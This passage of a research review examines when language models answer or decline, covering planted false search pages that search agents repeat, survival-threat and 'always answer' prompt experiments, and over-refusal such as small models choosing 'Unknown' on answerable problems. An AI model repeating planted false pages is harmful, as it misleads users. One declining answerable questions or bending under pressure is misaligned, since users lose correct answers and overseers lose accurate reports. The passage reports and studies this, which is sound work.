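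In another supplier task, GPT-5.4 searched long enough to find everything it needed but still gave the false page's answer. By its seventh search, it had found records showing that Palisade Coatings had a current certificate and three punctual deliveries, and that a Rook Machining shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06. It ran two more searches and then answered Rook Machining.

The researchers then varied the instructions and the evidence for GPT-5.4:

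| Change | Correct with the false page, out of 100 | Adopted the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |
| Requirement to cite two independent records | 64 | 21.0% |
| False page presented as an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| False page presented as an official audit | 12 | 82.7% |
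| One chain replaced by a true report that states the answer | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records supplied, with no searching | 91 | 8.0% |

The percentages refer to the 81 tasks that GPT-5.4 had solved without the false page, except in the last row, which covers all 100.

The two detailed instructions worked much better than the general one, so GPT-5.4 could use the records when told how. But both included a warning about summaries that directly state an answer, which is the kind of false document this test used. Someone who doesn't know what kind of false document to expect could give only the general instruction, and with that GPT-5.4 still adopted the false answer most of the time. The source of a claim had some effect, since GPT-5.4 relied less on the forum post than on the trade review.

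### When the evidence is already in the context

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, November 2026) found that models adopted false answers far less often. The researchers first collected wrong answers that four open-weight models had given from memory. They then asked each model the questions it had missed again, with its own wrong answer placed earlier in the conversation as a false hint. In the main experiment, the models could not search but received passages, at least one of which contained the correct answer.

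When the hint was a confident statement ("The answer is ..."), the models repeated it in 9.1% of their replies. In another version, the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

| Model | Adopted the confident hint | Adopted the insistent user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 27.5% | 49.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.1% | 1.1% |
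| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Nemotron accounted for about six in seven cases where a model adopted the confident hint, so the 9.1% average doesn't describe any of the four models well.

This study did record declines. When the user insisted, gpt-oss-120b declined 8.3% of the questions, compared with 0.4% without a hint, although the passages contained the answer. It was more likely to decline than to agree with the user. The request to "confirm" may have caused some of the declines, since a model that can't confirm a claim may say so without giving the right answer.

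Several differences between the two studies could explain why the agents in *DRNOISE* adopted the false answer so much more often:

| | *DRNOISE* | Pagadala and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the false answer | A page in the search results | The model's own earlier answer |
| Finding the true evidence | The agent had to search | The researchers supplied it |
| Form of the true evidence | Records to combine, none stating the answer | Passages that contain the answer |
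| Models | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three others | Four models with public weights |

The need to search probably matters most. When *DRNOISE* supplied all the records to GPT-5.4, the model adopted the false answer in only 8 of 100 tasks, close to the 9.1% in the other study. The comparison with runs that required searching is fairly strong because the model and tasks were the same, although supplying the records also guarantees that the model has complete evidence.

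The form of the evidence matters too. GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer less than half as often when one true report stated the correct answer directly, even though it still had to search. An agent looking for an answer will naturally favor a page that states one in a sentence over a set of delivery records.

Searching can't be the whole explanation. Pagadala and colleagues also tested two of their models as search agents, and after a wrong hint, Qwen3.5 gave the hinted answer to 10% of questions and Nemotron to 21%, compared with 2% and 3% without a hint. These rates are far below those in the first study, but the hint was tentative ("My best guess without searching is ...") and came from the conversation rather than from a source the agent had found. The studies have no models in common, so differences between models may also explain part of the gap.

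The way the studies count adoption does not explain the gap. On questions that the four models answered correctly without a hint, they adopted the confident hint only 5.9% of the time, which makes the gap slightly wider.

The hints were much more harmful when the passages were on topic but lacked the answer. Of the 383 such questions that Gemma declined without a hint, it still declined 190 when given a confident hint, but gave the hinted answer to 160. A model that is good at declining when evidence is missing can therefore decline much less often when something in its context proposes an answer.

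Even when the right page was at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. In another 51 runs, Nemotron had the decisive passage in its context from the start, but in 19 of them it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. Counting every missing answer as a rejection would therefore make Nemotron look more cautious than it was.

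### Pages that nearly answer the question

A page can make a model answer when it should decline even if nothing on the page is false. In the drug questions that Rayeed and colleagues wrote, some pages named only the broad group to which the right disease belonged. Averaged over three models, these pages raised the rejection rate by 14.7 percentage points from its level when the same models got the same questions without a page. Pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its group raised it by 28.5 points.

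One such page reports that the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, while the answer in the database is a specific kind, *Klebsiella* pneumonia. All five models in the wider study answered with some kind of bacterial pneumonia rather than declining. The effect was strongest for groups with 20 or fewer members. Perhaps a narrow group seems closer to a full answer, although a guess within it is also more likely to be right.

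The same thing happened with questions about which species eat, infect or pollinate each other. When a page named only the genus or family of the right species, 22% to 28% of the models' answers were correct, close to the 20% expected from guessing among the five species.

The models gave little sign that they were guessing. On the vague drug pages, the larger models assigned their wrong answers an average probability of 77% to 99%. Instructing the models to decline when a page names only a broad category mostly made them more conservative on all pages. It raised rejections by 15.2 points on the vague pages, 14.0 points on silent pages and 9.1 points on pages that named the disease.

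The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without options, no model named the exact disease when the page was vague, and between 17.5% and 45% of the answers named the broad group instead. An answer such as "It treats pneumonia" is incomplete but true, and many users would prefer it to a rejection.

Ordinary search results can weaken caution in a similar way. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) selected 1,188 questions from existing datasets. Half were unanswerable because they asked about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), assumed something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or were ambiguous, such as a question about the capital of "Georgia", which could mean the country or the US state.

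Letting nine models search raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered their average rejection rate on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rejection rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rates of the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, so for most of these models the drop was small compared with the gain in accuracy.

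The search results made a much larger difference. The researchers had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none. When every document seemed to support an answer to an unanswerable question, the models declined only 16% to 20% of the time, compared with 89% to 99% when every document suggested there was no answer.

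These were different questions, so the documents may not have caused the whole difference. A question that attracts plausible answers may also be harder to recognize as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues expanded the collection with documents stating that the questions had no answer, rejections rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search often failed to retrieve those documents. The finding still points to a disadvantage of searching, because people write pages about the results of past World Cups but rarely write pages explaining that nobody knows who will win a future one.

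### Averages that hide changed answers

Text can also change a model's answer even if it doesn't suggest one. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built a benchmark called NoisyBench by adding unhelpful text to 11 existing tests. They used random documents, unrelated chat histories and distractors written to resemble each question. The distractors usually did the most harm, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 38% and a small DeepSeek model's by 81%.

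Those averages are harmonic means, which give the most weight to the lowest scores. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by 29% for Gemini and 45% for the DeepSeek model. Gemini's losses also varied widely by test. Its accuracy dropped from 84% to 33% on one test that requires combining several documents, but only from 88% to 83% on competition mathematics.

Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a search program and a calculator. The tools improved scores when the input was clean, but with any of the three kinds of added text, models with tools did worse than the same models without them. The researchers suggest that agents trust what their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps, which would fit the results of *DRNOISE*. NoisyBench measures task success rather than rejection, and its main results include no Claude model, so it provides little evidence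 about which families are conservative.

Newer models can seem almost immune to irrelevant text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four tests. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of them, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. But the researchers had each model answer every question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it, so they could also see what happened to individual questions. These are some of the results for a test of multiple-choice exam questions, in percentage points:

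| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average change per question, up or down | Average fall in the worst-affected tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The last two columns already exclude the change the researchers would expect from chance. Models became worse at some questions and better at others, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Random web pages caused similar instability in GPT-5.4, so the made-up words weren't the only cause.

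The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models on this test was zero. Zhang and colleagues did not test a Claude model in their main experiment or count rejections. Their results still matter for comparing families, because a test with only a few questions and one fixed set of irrelevant documents could favor one model by luck.

But this kind of instability can't explain the effect of the false pages. In the detailed *DRNOISE* run, GPT-5.4 lost 69 correct answers when the researchers added the false page, and 68 of those changed to the answer on that page.

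## What makes a model conservative, and can users change it?

Training probably sets most of a model's threshold for declining to answer, but nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can trace a model family's tendency to decline to a particular training choice. The companies keep most of their training data and methods secret, and outsiders can't retrain Claude or GPT without one part of its training to see what changes. Any explanation of why Claude declined more than GPT in some tests is therefore a hypothesis. The evidence about training in general is better, because researchers can experiment on models with public weights, and the evidence about instructions is better still, because anyone can vary them.

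### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because developers reward them for it, and they address the two main stages of training separately. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate its training text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can know only the ones it has seen. Kalai and colleagues relate writing true statements to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. They imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of plausible errors, in which the model accepts any statement that it considers likely enough. They then prove that

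error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could make, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real ones, which should be small after this stage. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. A model judging birthdays it has never seen can do little better than guess, so its error rate when judging is close to one half. Nearly every such birthday it writes will therefore be wrong.

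According to a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is that the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of the share never seen.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate the text poorly. Developers therefore have to teach the model when to decline in the second stage, when they turn it into a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual way of scoring models discourages declining. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or declining. If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so even a wild guess scores better on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".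 The tenth could give partial credit, though perhaps less than it gave to a fair reply containing invented facts. Supplying documents doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores higher on average whenever the documents leave the answer uncertain.

The arithmetic is clearly right, but how much these scores affect what models learn is less certain. The argument is based on how benchmarks work, not on an experiment that trains the same model under two scoring rules.

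The argument also doesn't easily explain differences between families. The same public leaderboards rank Claude, GPT and Gemini, so the incentive should push all three toward guessing. Explaining why Claude Opus 4.1 guessed less than GPT-5 in the first AA-Omniscience results requires another assumption, perhaps that Anthropic cared less about those leaderboards or rewarded admissions of ignorance in training. A year later, when Claude and Gemini had roughly swapped places, the opposite explanation would be needed. Developers may have started training for tests like AA-Omniscience that deduct points for wrong answers, but several months after that benchmark appeared, GPT-5.5 still usually guessed when it didn't know the answer.

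### What each stage of training does

Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench to study how training affects whether models decline to answer. The benchmark combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should decline, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. The researchers compared two models trained to reason at length, versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The extra training is therefore the likely cause of any difference within each pair.

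Reasoning training reduced appropriate refusals to answer by 24% on average. The drop extended to mathematics and science, the focus of such training. Some of the unanswerable questions were ordinary problems with everything but the final question deleted, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the problem anyway. Letting the Qwen-based model reason for longer helped it solve more of the answerable problems, but its refusals to answer the unanswerable ones stayed level or fell.

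These models often detected that something was wrong, but their reasoning expressed more uncertainty than their final answers, which tended to be definite. So the training seems to have affected both whether the models were uncertain and how they acted on that uncertainty.

Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effects of each training stage using Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The first stage trains the model to imitate example replies, and the second trains it on people's or models' preferences between replies. Both generally increased appropriate rejections. Muhamed and colleagues also found that preference training raised refusal accuracy in RefusalBench. The third stage, which rewards correct answers, as checked by a program, reduced rejections. This is what we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument, because the model gets no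 reward for declining.

However, rejections fell sharply in the first stage for questions whose context lacked a key detail, the category closest to a search that returns inadequate documents. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example replies included too few such questions. If so, a model could learn to decline questions that no one can answer but still guess what a contract says when the detail it needs is missing.

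These results are a poor guide to the current families. AbstentionBench's main comparisons cover old models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and no Claude model. Some newer reasoning models are very cautious, as GPT-6 Astra was on the Arctic questions. Reasoning training evidently need not make a model aggressive, and what the training rewards may matter more than how long the model thinks.

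Training can also make models decline too readily. Ling and colleagues found that models often chose an added "Unknown" option on logic problems they could have answered. They also compared Gemma 4 models before and after instruction training. In the small models, training raised accuracy but also made them choose "Unknown" much more often on problems that had an answer. This increase in "Unknown" answers mostly disappeared in the two largest models.

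The researchers suggest that the training examples use "unknown" both for questions that have no answer and for questions that are too hard. A small model might learn to produce the word without learning when it applies. The models' explanations fit this idea. When the researchers asked models why they had declined, the models gave a problem with the question as the reason in at least 94.6% of cases, although all of these questions had answers.

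Different mixtures of this training could give each family its own threshold for answering. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on different mixtures and measuring how often they reject supported and unsupported questions, but each existing study varies only part of the training.

### What developers say they want

Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. But a general aim in such a document doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before a model answers, so it can't by itself explain why one model is more cautious than another.

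thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, reproduces the default behaviors from the first version. They include "Express uncertainty" and "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", but also "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping". A model with a vague passage about a drug could cite the first of these in favor of declining and the last in favor of naming the likeliest disease. Two companies could adopt exactly the same three sentences and still train models that behave very differently, because none of the sentences states how much doubt is too much.

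A published aim can also differ from what a model does. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec, which sets defaults for honesty and factuality, "a north star" that OpenAI is still bringing its models closer to. OpenAI had listed expressing uncertainty as a default before GPT-5 came out, yet in the first AA-Omniscience results GPT-5 usually guessed when it lacked the answer. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, the Spec contains commitments about the intent behind training, but that intent doesn't show how strongly the training rewarded a model for declining.

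### Telling a model to be careful

Users can't retrain Claude or GPT, but they can tell these models not to make things up. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the downside of this instruction in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into text from Balzac's novels, so models could not answer from memory. They asked about facts the text stated, conclusions that followed from it, and things it never mentioned. The text filled between 10% and 100% of each model's maximum input length, and the facts appeared at ten different depths.

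The ordinary prompt told models to find the answer or infer it directly from the story. The cautious prompt added that if the story neither stated nor implied the answer, the model should reply that the text did not mention it. It also prohibited guessing and ended with "Don't make it up." These are the results with the longest texts, under the ordinary prompt and then the cautious one:

| Model | Stated facts found | Correct inferences | Avoided inventing an answer |
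|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |

The cautious prompt made ChatGPT-5-mini much less likely to invent answers, but also much less likely to report facts that were there. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "Safety Tax". The other three models barely changed, so it is not a general price of asking for care. (The grading treated wrong answers and rejections alike, so some of the lost answers may have been errors, but the fall in invented answers suggests that most were rejections.)

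Whether the cautious prompt helped overall depended on the length of the text. Averaged over all lengths, it lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's score by 6 points on stated facts and 4 on inferences, and raised it by 16 on questions that the text didn't answer. At full length, it lowered the first two scores by 17 and 20 points and raised the third by 17. Someone who asks the three kinds of question equally often, and considers each kind of failure equally bad, would want the cautious prompt in general but not for texts near the model's limit.

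Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also report that ChatGPT-5-mini failed to find any of ten facts that were clustered around the middle of a full-length text. The cautious prompt can't explain this failure, because it also happened with the ordinary prompt.

The cautious prompt both warned the model and gave it a sentence to decline with, and the sentence alone may have had an effect. When "Unknown" was added to the possible answers in the harder of Ling and colleagues' two sets of logic problems, GPT-5.4 nano chose it 69.4% of the time, even though the prompt contained no warning. Its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose "Unknown" for 42.4% of the same problems and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for 38.6%. In both studies, a small GPT model became the most conservative when the prompt gave it a way to decline, although the GPT family has the opposite reputation.

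Ling and colleagues argue that the option to decline changes a model's final choice more than its reasoning. Adding the option cut accuracy by about 20 points, but when a separate program inferred conclusions from the models' reasoning, the program's error rate rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%. Among the problems the models declined, the program classified 40.6% of the reasoning as reaching the right conclusion and 37.4% as reaching a wrong one, so the result doesn't show that the models usually had the right answer and suppressed it.

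More specific instructions may work better. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described when a model should decline. With it, both ordinary and reasoning models correctly declined more often, and the share of their rejections that were appropriate did not fall much. But that share can hold steady even if a model declines more supported questions, as long as it also declines more unsupported ones.

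Telling a model to rely only on a document can make it too literal. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six models on a guessing game in which one copy of a model asks yes-or-no questions to work out which Wikipedia paragraph another copy has been given. The first version of the instructions told the second copy to answer from the paragraph alone, and only 21% of its 24 replies were "yes", when about half should have been. A paragraph about a Spanish company may not mention that Spain is in Europe, so a model following that instruction exactly would answer "no" when asked whether the company is European.

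Potash then told the models to use ordinary world knowledge and warned them against defaulting to "no", but Claude Opus 5 still did. Potash inspected 34 of its replies that three AI judges agreed were wrong. In 32 of them, Opus 5 answered "no" on a point that the first sentence of the paragraph settled. Opus 5 won 28 of its 68 games, while the other five models each won between 45 and 56.

A wrong "no" is different from a rejection, but a reluctance to confirm what a text supports could cause both. It could lead a model to report that a long document lacks an answer it contains, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Chroma's tests. This shared cause is a guess, and the two tests used different Claude models.

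### Telling a model always to answer

Companies that build products on these models often tell them to do the opposite and answer every question. In 2026 an independent researcher tested such an instruction on 11 models, using 291 tasks that included unanswerable questions, ambiguous requests and flawed solutions. The researcher told the models to choose a letter every time and never to say they had too little information.

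Accuracy fell clearly in eight of the 11 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 26.9 percentage points and GPT-5.4 lost 15.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 2.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 2.9, which could be due to chance. The third model without a clear drop was Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that started with the lowest score.

The experiment was originally meant to test whether threatening a model's survival would make it deceive people. Threats without the instruction had almost no effect. Threats combined with the instruction cut the share of unanswerable questions that DeepSeek V4 Pro declined from 100% to 15.7%, while its accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still declined every unanswerable question.

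This is some of the strongest evidence that the Claude family is cautious, but it partly measures obedience, because the instruction forbade declining and the scoring then marked models down for not declining. A model that kept refusing despite the instruction would annoy a teacher who wants a best guess at every exam question, but a clinic would be glad of the refusals if its software supplier had added the instruction without much thought.

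Ability doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost equal accuracy without the instruction (84.0% and 84.7%). Anthropic's constitution could explain it, but Anthropic's models differ from Google's in many other ways, and nobody outside the companies can change only the constitution to test this.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's cautious prompt hardly changed Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior either, so prompting may not make that model much more or less cautious. Claude Opus 4.7, however, declined more than twice as many sound tasks when given Liu and colleagues' firm checking instruction for agents.

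### How the request lets a model decline

Sometimes a model detects the problem but has no convenient way to report it. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studied this with questions about steel beams and spinning turbine disks. A beam collapses if the load is too great, and a disk bursts if it spins too fast. The researchers calculated each limit by two independent methods, then set loads and speeds at chosen distances above or below it.

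Each beam problem asked for four quantities. Three don't depend on the stated load, so they have valid answers even if that load would destroy the beam. The fourth, the bending moment that remains after the load is applied and removed, has no valid value if the beam has collapsed. The model had to label its whole reply either "solved" or "cannot solve".

In the first round, Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams. It could do the calculation, since it worked out the limits very precisely when asked for them separately. In one case where the load was 30% above the limit, Opus 5 stated that the load exceeded it but still gave a value for the remaining bending moment and marked the problem "solved".

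One possible reason is that reporting "cannot solve" would have meant withholding three good answers. Yang and Wang therefore compared three reporting rules. Under the ordinary rule, the model was to report "cannot solve" only when it could not give a valid answer. Under the reworded rule, it was to do so if *any* requested quantity had no valid value. Under the third, each quantity had its own status.

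| Reporting rule | Impossible beams rejected by Opus 5 | Impossible disks rejected by Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 20 | 13 of 18 |
| Reworded | 10 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Separate status for each answer | 14 of 20 | 17 of 18 |

Opus 5 rejected no valid problems under any of the rules, so the extra rejections were all of invalid problems. Rewording the rule made a clear difference for the beams. The four further rejections with separate statuses could be due to chance.

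However, further tests counted against the idea that Opus 5 was protecting its good answers. Rejecting a disk problem loses only one valid answer, so Yang and Wang expected separate statuses to recover few of the missed disks, but they recovered four out of five. The researchers also asked about new beams with either zero or three other quantities. If the model were protecting good answers, it should have rejected fewer beams when rejection meant losing three of them, but under the reworded rule its rejections rose from 14 of 20 to 18 of 20.

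The benefit of separate statuses didn't carry over reliably to new problems either. In a later set, separate statuses again produced four more rejections of beams than the reworded rule did, but fewer of disks. A user who found a wording that worked on one set would have to check it again on the next.

Yang and Wang got much better results when they asked only whether the stated load or speed was possible. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs in the new set and none of the valid ones, whereas it had accepted 21 of those 40 when asked for full answers under the reworded rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was tested only on the beams, rejected all 20 impossible beams. This suggests asking whether a problem has a solution before asking for the solution, although Yang and Wang say that how much this would help in practice still needs testing.

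It may not help as much with documents as with a question like whether a beam will collapse, which a model can answer by calculation. In Setiawan's tests, telling small models to consider first whether their passages were sufficient did little to stop them from answering from a false passage.

Yang and Wang also tried telling the models that a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and declining would score zero, so answering had a better expected score than declining only above 90% confidence. Claude Opus 4.8 went from rejecting five of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, with no false rejections. But Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 valid beams. The results fit Kalai and colleagues' view that models respond to incentives, but the prompt also reminded the models that they could decline, which may explain much of the change.

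### Deciding question by question

An instruction applies to every question, including those the model would have handled well without it. Software around the model can instead check each answer and withhold the doubtful ones.

Joren and colleagues considered withholding every answer for which the documents were insufficient. This would have thrown away many good answers, because the leading models were often right on such questions anyway. They therefore combined the sufficiency of the documents with the model's confidence:

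1. A small model reads the documents in chunks of 1,600 tokens. If any one chunk could support an answer, it labels the context sufficient.
2. The answering model gives its two most likely answers and a probability that each is correct. The software keeps the likelier one. (For models with public weights, the researchers instead sampled 20 answers and had the model judge their correctness repeatedly.)
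3. A simple statistical formula, logistic regression, combines the label and the probability into an estimate of the risk that the answer is wrong. The researchers fitted it to examples with known answers.
4. The software withholds the answer if the estimated risk is above a chosen cut-off.

An answer given with 80% confidence might therefore pass only if the documents are sufficient. The operator can also adjust the cut-off, restoring an option that the old SQuAD programs had and chat models lack.

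Joren and colleagues compared this method with using confidence alone, while keeping the share of questions answered the same. On HotpotQA, accuracy improved by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions, and by more than 10% for Gemma 27B when it answered only the questions it was surest of. On Musique, where Gemma was right 18.4% of the time, adding the label did not improve on confidence alone. The first step can also fail when the evidence is split across chunks. If one chunk names a company's supplier and another gives the supplier's address, neither is enough on its own to show where the company's supplier is.

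The researchers also tried to make the models more cautious by training them on examples with the answer "I don't know". The retrained models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. Retraining made one of them, Mistral 3, decline more often but give fewer correct answers.

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a model's answer comes from the documents it was given. Suppose a user asks who runs P&G, and the documents discuss only the company's products. The model may confidently give a name it remembers from training. The method is to replace P&G with an invented company name throughout the question and the documents and ask again. The model has no memories of the invented company, so it will probably give a different answer or say that the documents don't name the chief executive.

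The software makes three such copies, each with different invented names for the people, organizations, places and dates. If the documents do name the chief executive, that name changes as well, and the model should give the new one. The software translates each answer back into the original names and calculates

*s* = (number of translated answers that match the original answer) ÷ 3

It withholds the original answer if *s* is below 0.60, so at least two of the three copies must agree. Invented names separated supported answers from unsupported ones better than real names did. In a test with GPT-5.1, answers from the copies with invented names matched the original 80% of the time when the documents supported it and 22% when they didn't. With the names of other real people and places, the rates were 69% and 48%, perhaps because the model recalled facts about them.

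These are the shares of questions that GPT-5.1 declined under several methods. All the FaithEval questions used here were unanswerable, while those in the other two datasets had answers.

| Method | FaithEval | HotpotQA | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Prompt encouraging it to decline | 38.7% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Score for whether documents are sufficient | 70.7% | 14.3% | 49.6% |
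| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Twin Worlds caught about as many unanswerable questions as the sufficiency score did but rejected almost no answerable ones. It therefore distinguished between the two better, rather than just declining more readily. However, these results come from different datasets, and the gains were smaller on FEVER, which mixes claims that the evidence settles with claims that it doesn't. GPT-5.1's accuracy on FEVER rose from 62.6% to 65.5%, and the other two models tested gained about nine points each.

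Nguyen and colleagues also report that Twin Worlds declined 71% of 200 hard unanswerable questions, compared with 11% for the sufficiency score and 9% for a method that checks whether repeated answers agree. They had chosen those questions because both of the other methods favored answering them, so their low rates were almost guaranteed. A fairer comparison is with the best method they hadn't used to choose the questions, which declined 31%, still far less than Twin Worlds.

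Twin Worlds needs four answers per question instead of one, and it works only when names and similar details carry the meaning, so it wouldn't help with the engineering problems. It also offers little protection against a planted false document. If a leaflet gives the wrong year for the lighthouse's first electric lamp, each copy of the leaflet will give a correspondingly wrong year, the model will repeat it, and all three answers will match. Joren and colleagues' sufficiency label has the same weakness.

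## When is it better to decline than to answer?

Software that withholds doubtful answers needs a cut-off, which should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one. It should be stricter for a nurse checking a dose than for someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz, who can tolerate many errors.

### The reject-option rule

Long before language models existed, researchers studied whether to answer or decline in programs that recognize patterns such as printed letters. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow gave an optimal rule for when to decline in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

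Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and declining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which happens when

p > k / (1 + k)

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

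Most ordinary benchmarks have a k of zero, which is why guessing always pays on them.

Instead of points, Chow's version assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a correct one and c to a rejection. The program should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c. This is the same rule, with c = 1/(1 + k). In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the program should answer only above 80%. It only needs to know whether its chance of being right is above that threshold, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

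Kalai and colleagues propose writing the rule into the instructions of popular benchmarks. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and the model would lose t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) They point out that some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, also deducted marks for wrong answers. If a question has five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point puts the threshold at 20%, so a blind guess gains nothing on average.

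Any scoring rule implies a judgement about harm. *TIAR* (2026) notes that a training reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining sets the threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. The net score in AA-Omniscience uses the same points, so it has the same threshold.

The rule also assumes that someone knows p. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, warns that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the confidence scores are only estimates. In that case, choosing the cut-off from measured error rates is better. The survey also describes systems with several cut-offs, which make sense if some mistakes do more harm than others. A hospital could use a low cut-off for questions about visiting hours and a high one for questions about doses.

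### When the conservative model wins

The same scoring can compare two models. With half the questions unsupported, the invented Model A gave 88 correct and 78 wrong answers to 200 questions, while the more conservative Model B gave 62 and 23. Their scores are

A: 88 − 78k

B: 62 − 23k

A gives 81 more answers than B, but these add only 26 correct answers (32%) and 55 wrong ones. They are therefore worth giving only if k, the harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right one does, is below 26/55, or about 0.47. B is better even if a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right one does good.

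The break-even point depends heavily on the share of unsupported questions, u:

k = 0.26(1 − u) / [0.05(1 − u) + 0.5u]

On average, A gives 26 more correct answers and 5 more wrong answers than B per 100 supported questions. Per 100 unsupported questions, A gives 50 more wrong answers than B.

| Share of questions that are unsupported | B is better if k is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 2.5 |
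| 25% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.17 |

If k is 1, as in the net score, the conservative model, B, is better once more than about 30% of the questions are unsupported. If k is 3, the threshold is about 7%. Noise favors B because it makes more of the extra answers from A, the aggressive model, wrong. When the documents support every question, 84% of those extra answers are right, but when the documents support only half the questions, most are wrong.

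The better of two models may still not be good enough to use. When half the questions are unsupported and k is 3, B scores −7 and A scores −146, so a program that declined every question would score higher than both.

Real models can have very different break-even points. In LIT-RAGBench, Claude Sonnet 4 gave five fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on the unanswerable questions, but it also gave as many as 21 fewer correct answers. Its caution would be worthwhile only if k, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one, were above about 4.

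Chatbots that answer questions about the news provide a larger example. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives the first two rows of this table, and the third is the remainder:

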